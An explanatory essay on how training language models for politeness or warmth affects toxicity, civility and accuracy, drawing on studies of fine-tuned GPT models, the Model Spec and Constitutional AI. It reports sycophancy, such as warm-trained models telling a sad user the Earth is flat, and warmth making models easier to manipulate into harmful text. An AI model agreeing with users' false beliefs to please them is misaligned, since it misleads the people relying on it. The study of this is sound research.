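Fine-tuning a model on a forum's posts directly teaches it the forum's manners, whether or not anyone prefers them. Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Incivility and Rigidity*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Twitter replies to members of Congress and on posts from the moderated Reddit community Change My View. They had the models write political arguments and scored the arguments with Perspective. For comparison, they gave GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning a few of the posts as examples in its prompt.

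| Who wrote the arguments | Respect, Twitter | Toxicity, Twitter | Respect, Reddit | Toxicity, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

With examples alone, GPT-3.5 was much less toxic than the people it was imitating. After fine-tuning on a few thousand posts, it was about as toxic as they were and slightly less respectful. This small amount of fine-tuning was evidently enough to override the polite style it had learned from OpenAI's training.

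Churina and Jaidka describe the model trained on Reddit as safer but more rigid. Yet its average toxicity was the highest in the table. The paper calls the difference from the human posts large, but the averages and their spread imply a small one. The models trained on Twitter did worse on finer measures such as personal attacks and incoherence, problems that an average toxicity score can hide.

Asking GPT-3.5 to be polite barely changed its respect score, which was 0.54 without the request and 0.55 with it for the two platforms combined. In one argument written with the request, the model added courteous phrases to an attack. It invited readers to "start a conversation and share ideas" about accountable government, then ended with hashtags calling a politician a crook and demanding that people vote her out.

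### Written principles

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Written principles can separate qualities that preference data mix together, because a developer can state which takes priority when they conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone is a default that a user can change without explicitly asking. If someone writes casually, the model can reply casually. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can change them.

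If the shopkeeper sounds upset, the model may become gentler without being told to, but her being upset should not make it accept her figures as sound. She could still ask it to write the strongest speech for her case, because she would be asking explicitly and would know what she was getting.

The Model Spec also covers conflicts between warmth and honesty. The model should be polite but avoid white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is stricter. It rules out white lies altogether, though the model may choose what to emphasise and how to phrase it kindly. Both companies thus treat tact as a way of expressing disagreement, which is close to civility understood as respect owed to other people.

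Neither approach requires a model to always be courteous. Under the Model Spec, a model should generally comply when a user asks to be mocked, because the request overrides the default against abuse. The reply would still receive a poor toxicity score, even though the only person it insults asked for it.

OpenAI already emphasized warmth in an earlier edition, describing its default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". That edition also tried to discourage excessive agreement. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted its models to act as a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise.

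Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is one way to train a model on written principles. A language model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to the principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits the principles better. The developers use these choices, instead of human ones, to train a reward model. The developers choose the principles, but the model still has to judge whether a reply is respectful, and it can make the same mistakes as any other judge.

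OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, so that staff and outsiders can agree or argue about what the models should do. It also trains its models toward the document and has published tests of how well they comply. OpenAI acknowledges its released models do not yet fully match the text. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and a model may follow a rule in familiar cases but not in new ones. The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants but not of how its models behave.

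### The cost of warmth

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it made the model too flattering. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier style by itself causes problems such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The study appeared in *Nature* after a 2025 preprint with much the same results.

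The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations with people and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. They told it to add empathy, reassurance and informal language without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o and four open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used human ratings and an automatic measure to confirm that the models had become warmer. The automatic measure compares how likely a text is after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said".

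The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was larger when the person asking was sad or mistaken.

| Message to the model | Extra errors after warmth training |
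|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, gives an example in which a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says he thinks it is. The original model corrects him, while the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right. Warm models also made some errors when the user had not stated a mistaken belief. Asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, one warm model said it was glad the user had asked and replied that many products do.

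Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they had not lost their abilities. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect from 7.4 to only 7.0 points.

In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so fine-tuning on a new style does not necessarily make a model less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth, but the difference in results is hard to explain without warmth.

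A direct, neutral reply can be civil, so this is not evidence that civility makes a model less accurate. Telling someone plainly that the Earth is round treats him as capable of hearing it. Under the instructions for the warm rewriting, replies had to validate the user's feelings, as if they came from his "closest and most supportive friend". A model might easily go on to validate the user's beliefs as well. Developers who reward compassion or affinity in the hope of more respectful replies risk teaching their models to do the same.

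### Less hostile and further apart

Agreement may also affect public debate if people use chatbots to write their comments. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied this in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. Using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people, they compared the change in comments after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the change at the same time a year earlier.

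The researchers measured a comment's political slant by checking whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress. After ChatGPT's release, comments by left-leaning writers moved further left, and comments by right-leaning writers moved further right. Each shift was about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its own side. Average toxicity fell by about 0.002 at the same time.

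That fall is small next to the average toxicity of 0.173, and few readers would notice it. Wang and colleagues point out that it would move a comment from the middle of the toxicity ranking to the least toxic fifth. This is possible because so many comments have nearly identical, very low scores.

Wang and colleagues argue that chatbots tend to agree politely with whatever they are answering. Comments that looked machine-assisted moved towards the position of the post they replied to. This softened disagreement between opponents, but it reinforced agreement among allies even more. If that is right, the discussion became more courteous partly because fewer people contradicted those they answered, whereas defenders of civil disagreement wanted people to keep disagreeing, but politely.

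The evidence for the chatbots' role is indirect, because nobody knows which comments they helped to write. The researchers used a detector that OpenAI had built for an older model, and counted as assisted the 30 per cent of comments it rated least likely to be human. Most of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed, yet the detector gave the average comment only a 28.6 per cent chance of being human, so it must often have misclassified human writing as machine-written.

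The two trends also appeared in different people. The shift in slant was strongest among occasional commenters, whose writing showed the clearest signs of assistance. Toxicity fell among the most active commenters, who showed few such signs, and did not change significantly among the occasional ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite machine-written comments improved the forum's general tone. Another possibility is that commenters became calmer after the midterm elections of 8 November 2022, since there was no comparable election the year before. The researchers tested whether the elections could explain the change in slant, but those tests don't show what caused the small fall in toxicity.

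### Training tone and accuracy separately

A developer could reply that none of these side effects is inevitable, because tone and accuracy are different qualities and training can target each. Ibrahim and colleagues write only that the two may not be independent "by default", and that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training that balances them better. Their cold models show that a large change of style, at least toward coldness, need not reduce accuracy.

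Raters in Kyrychenko and colleagues' study rewarded compassion slightly and good reasoning much more. Training a reward model on their ratings would therefore not teach it to favour kindness over sound argument. But this doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters can recognise a well-argued reply more easily than a true one.

Models seem to associate warmth with agreement even before anyone fine-tunes them. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed two of the original models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, errors also rose, though less consistently. When the question contained a false belief, the increase reached 12 points for one model and 14 for the other. The researchers suspect that the association comes from human writing, in which people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. If so, training for warmth will also strengthen the tendency to agree, unless the examples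 include warm replies that disagree with the user.

Suppose a developer collects replies to the shopkeeper that are warm and correct, warm and wrong, cold and correct, and cold and wrong. If the training data contain mostly warm replies that agree with the user, the model can't learn from them whether warmth or agreement is being rewarded. Adding comparisons in which a warm correction is preferred to a warm endorsement of the same mistake helps separate the two. The developer could also use separate rewards for accuracy and tone, so that a loss of accuracy is still detectable when tone improves.

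Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a remedy of this kind for a related problem. They found that training for warmth made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful text, which Ibrahim and colleagues had not seen in their test of harmful requests. To find out whether the cause was warmth itself or the way researchers construct the training examples, they rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. The models were thus trained on examples of staying kind to someone without going along with them. Cheung and Yang report improvements in three experiments on four models.

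They measured safety, so the result doesn't show that the same remedy would restore factual accuracy. A direct test would be to train a model on warm replies that correct unhappy, mistaken users, and then ask it the flat-Earth question.
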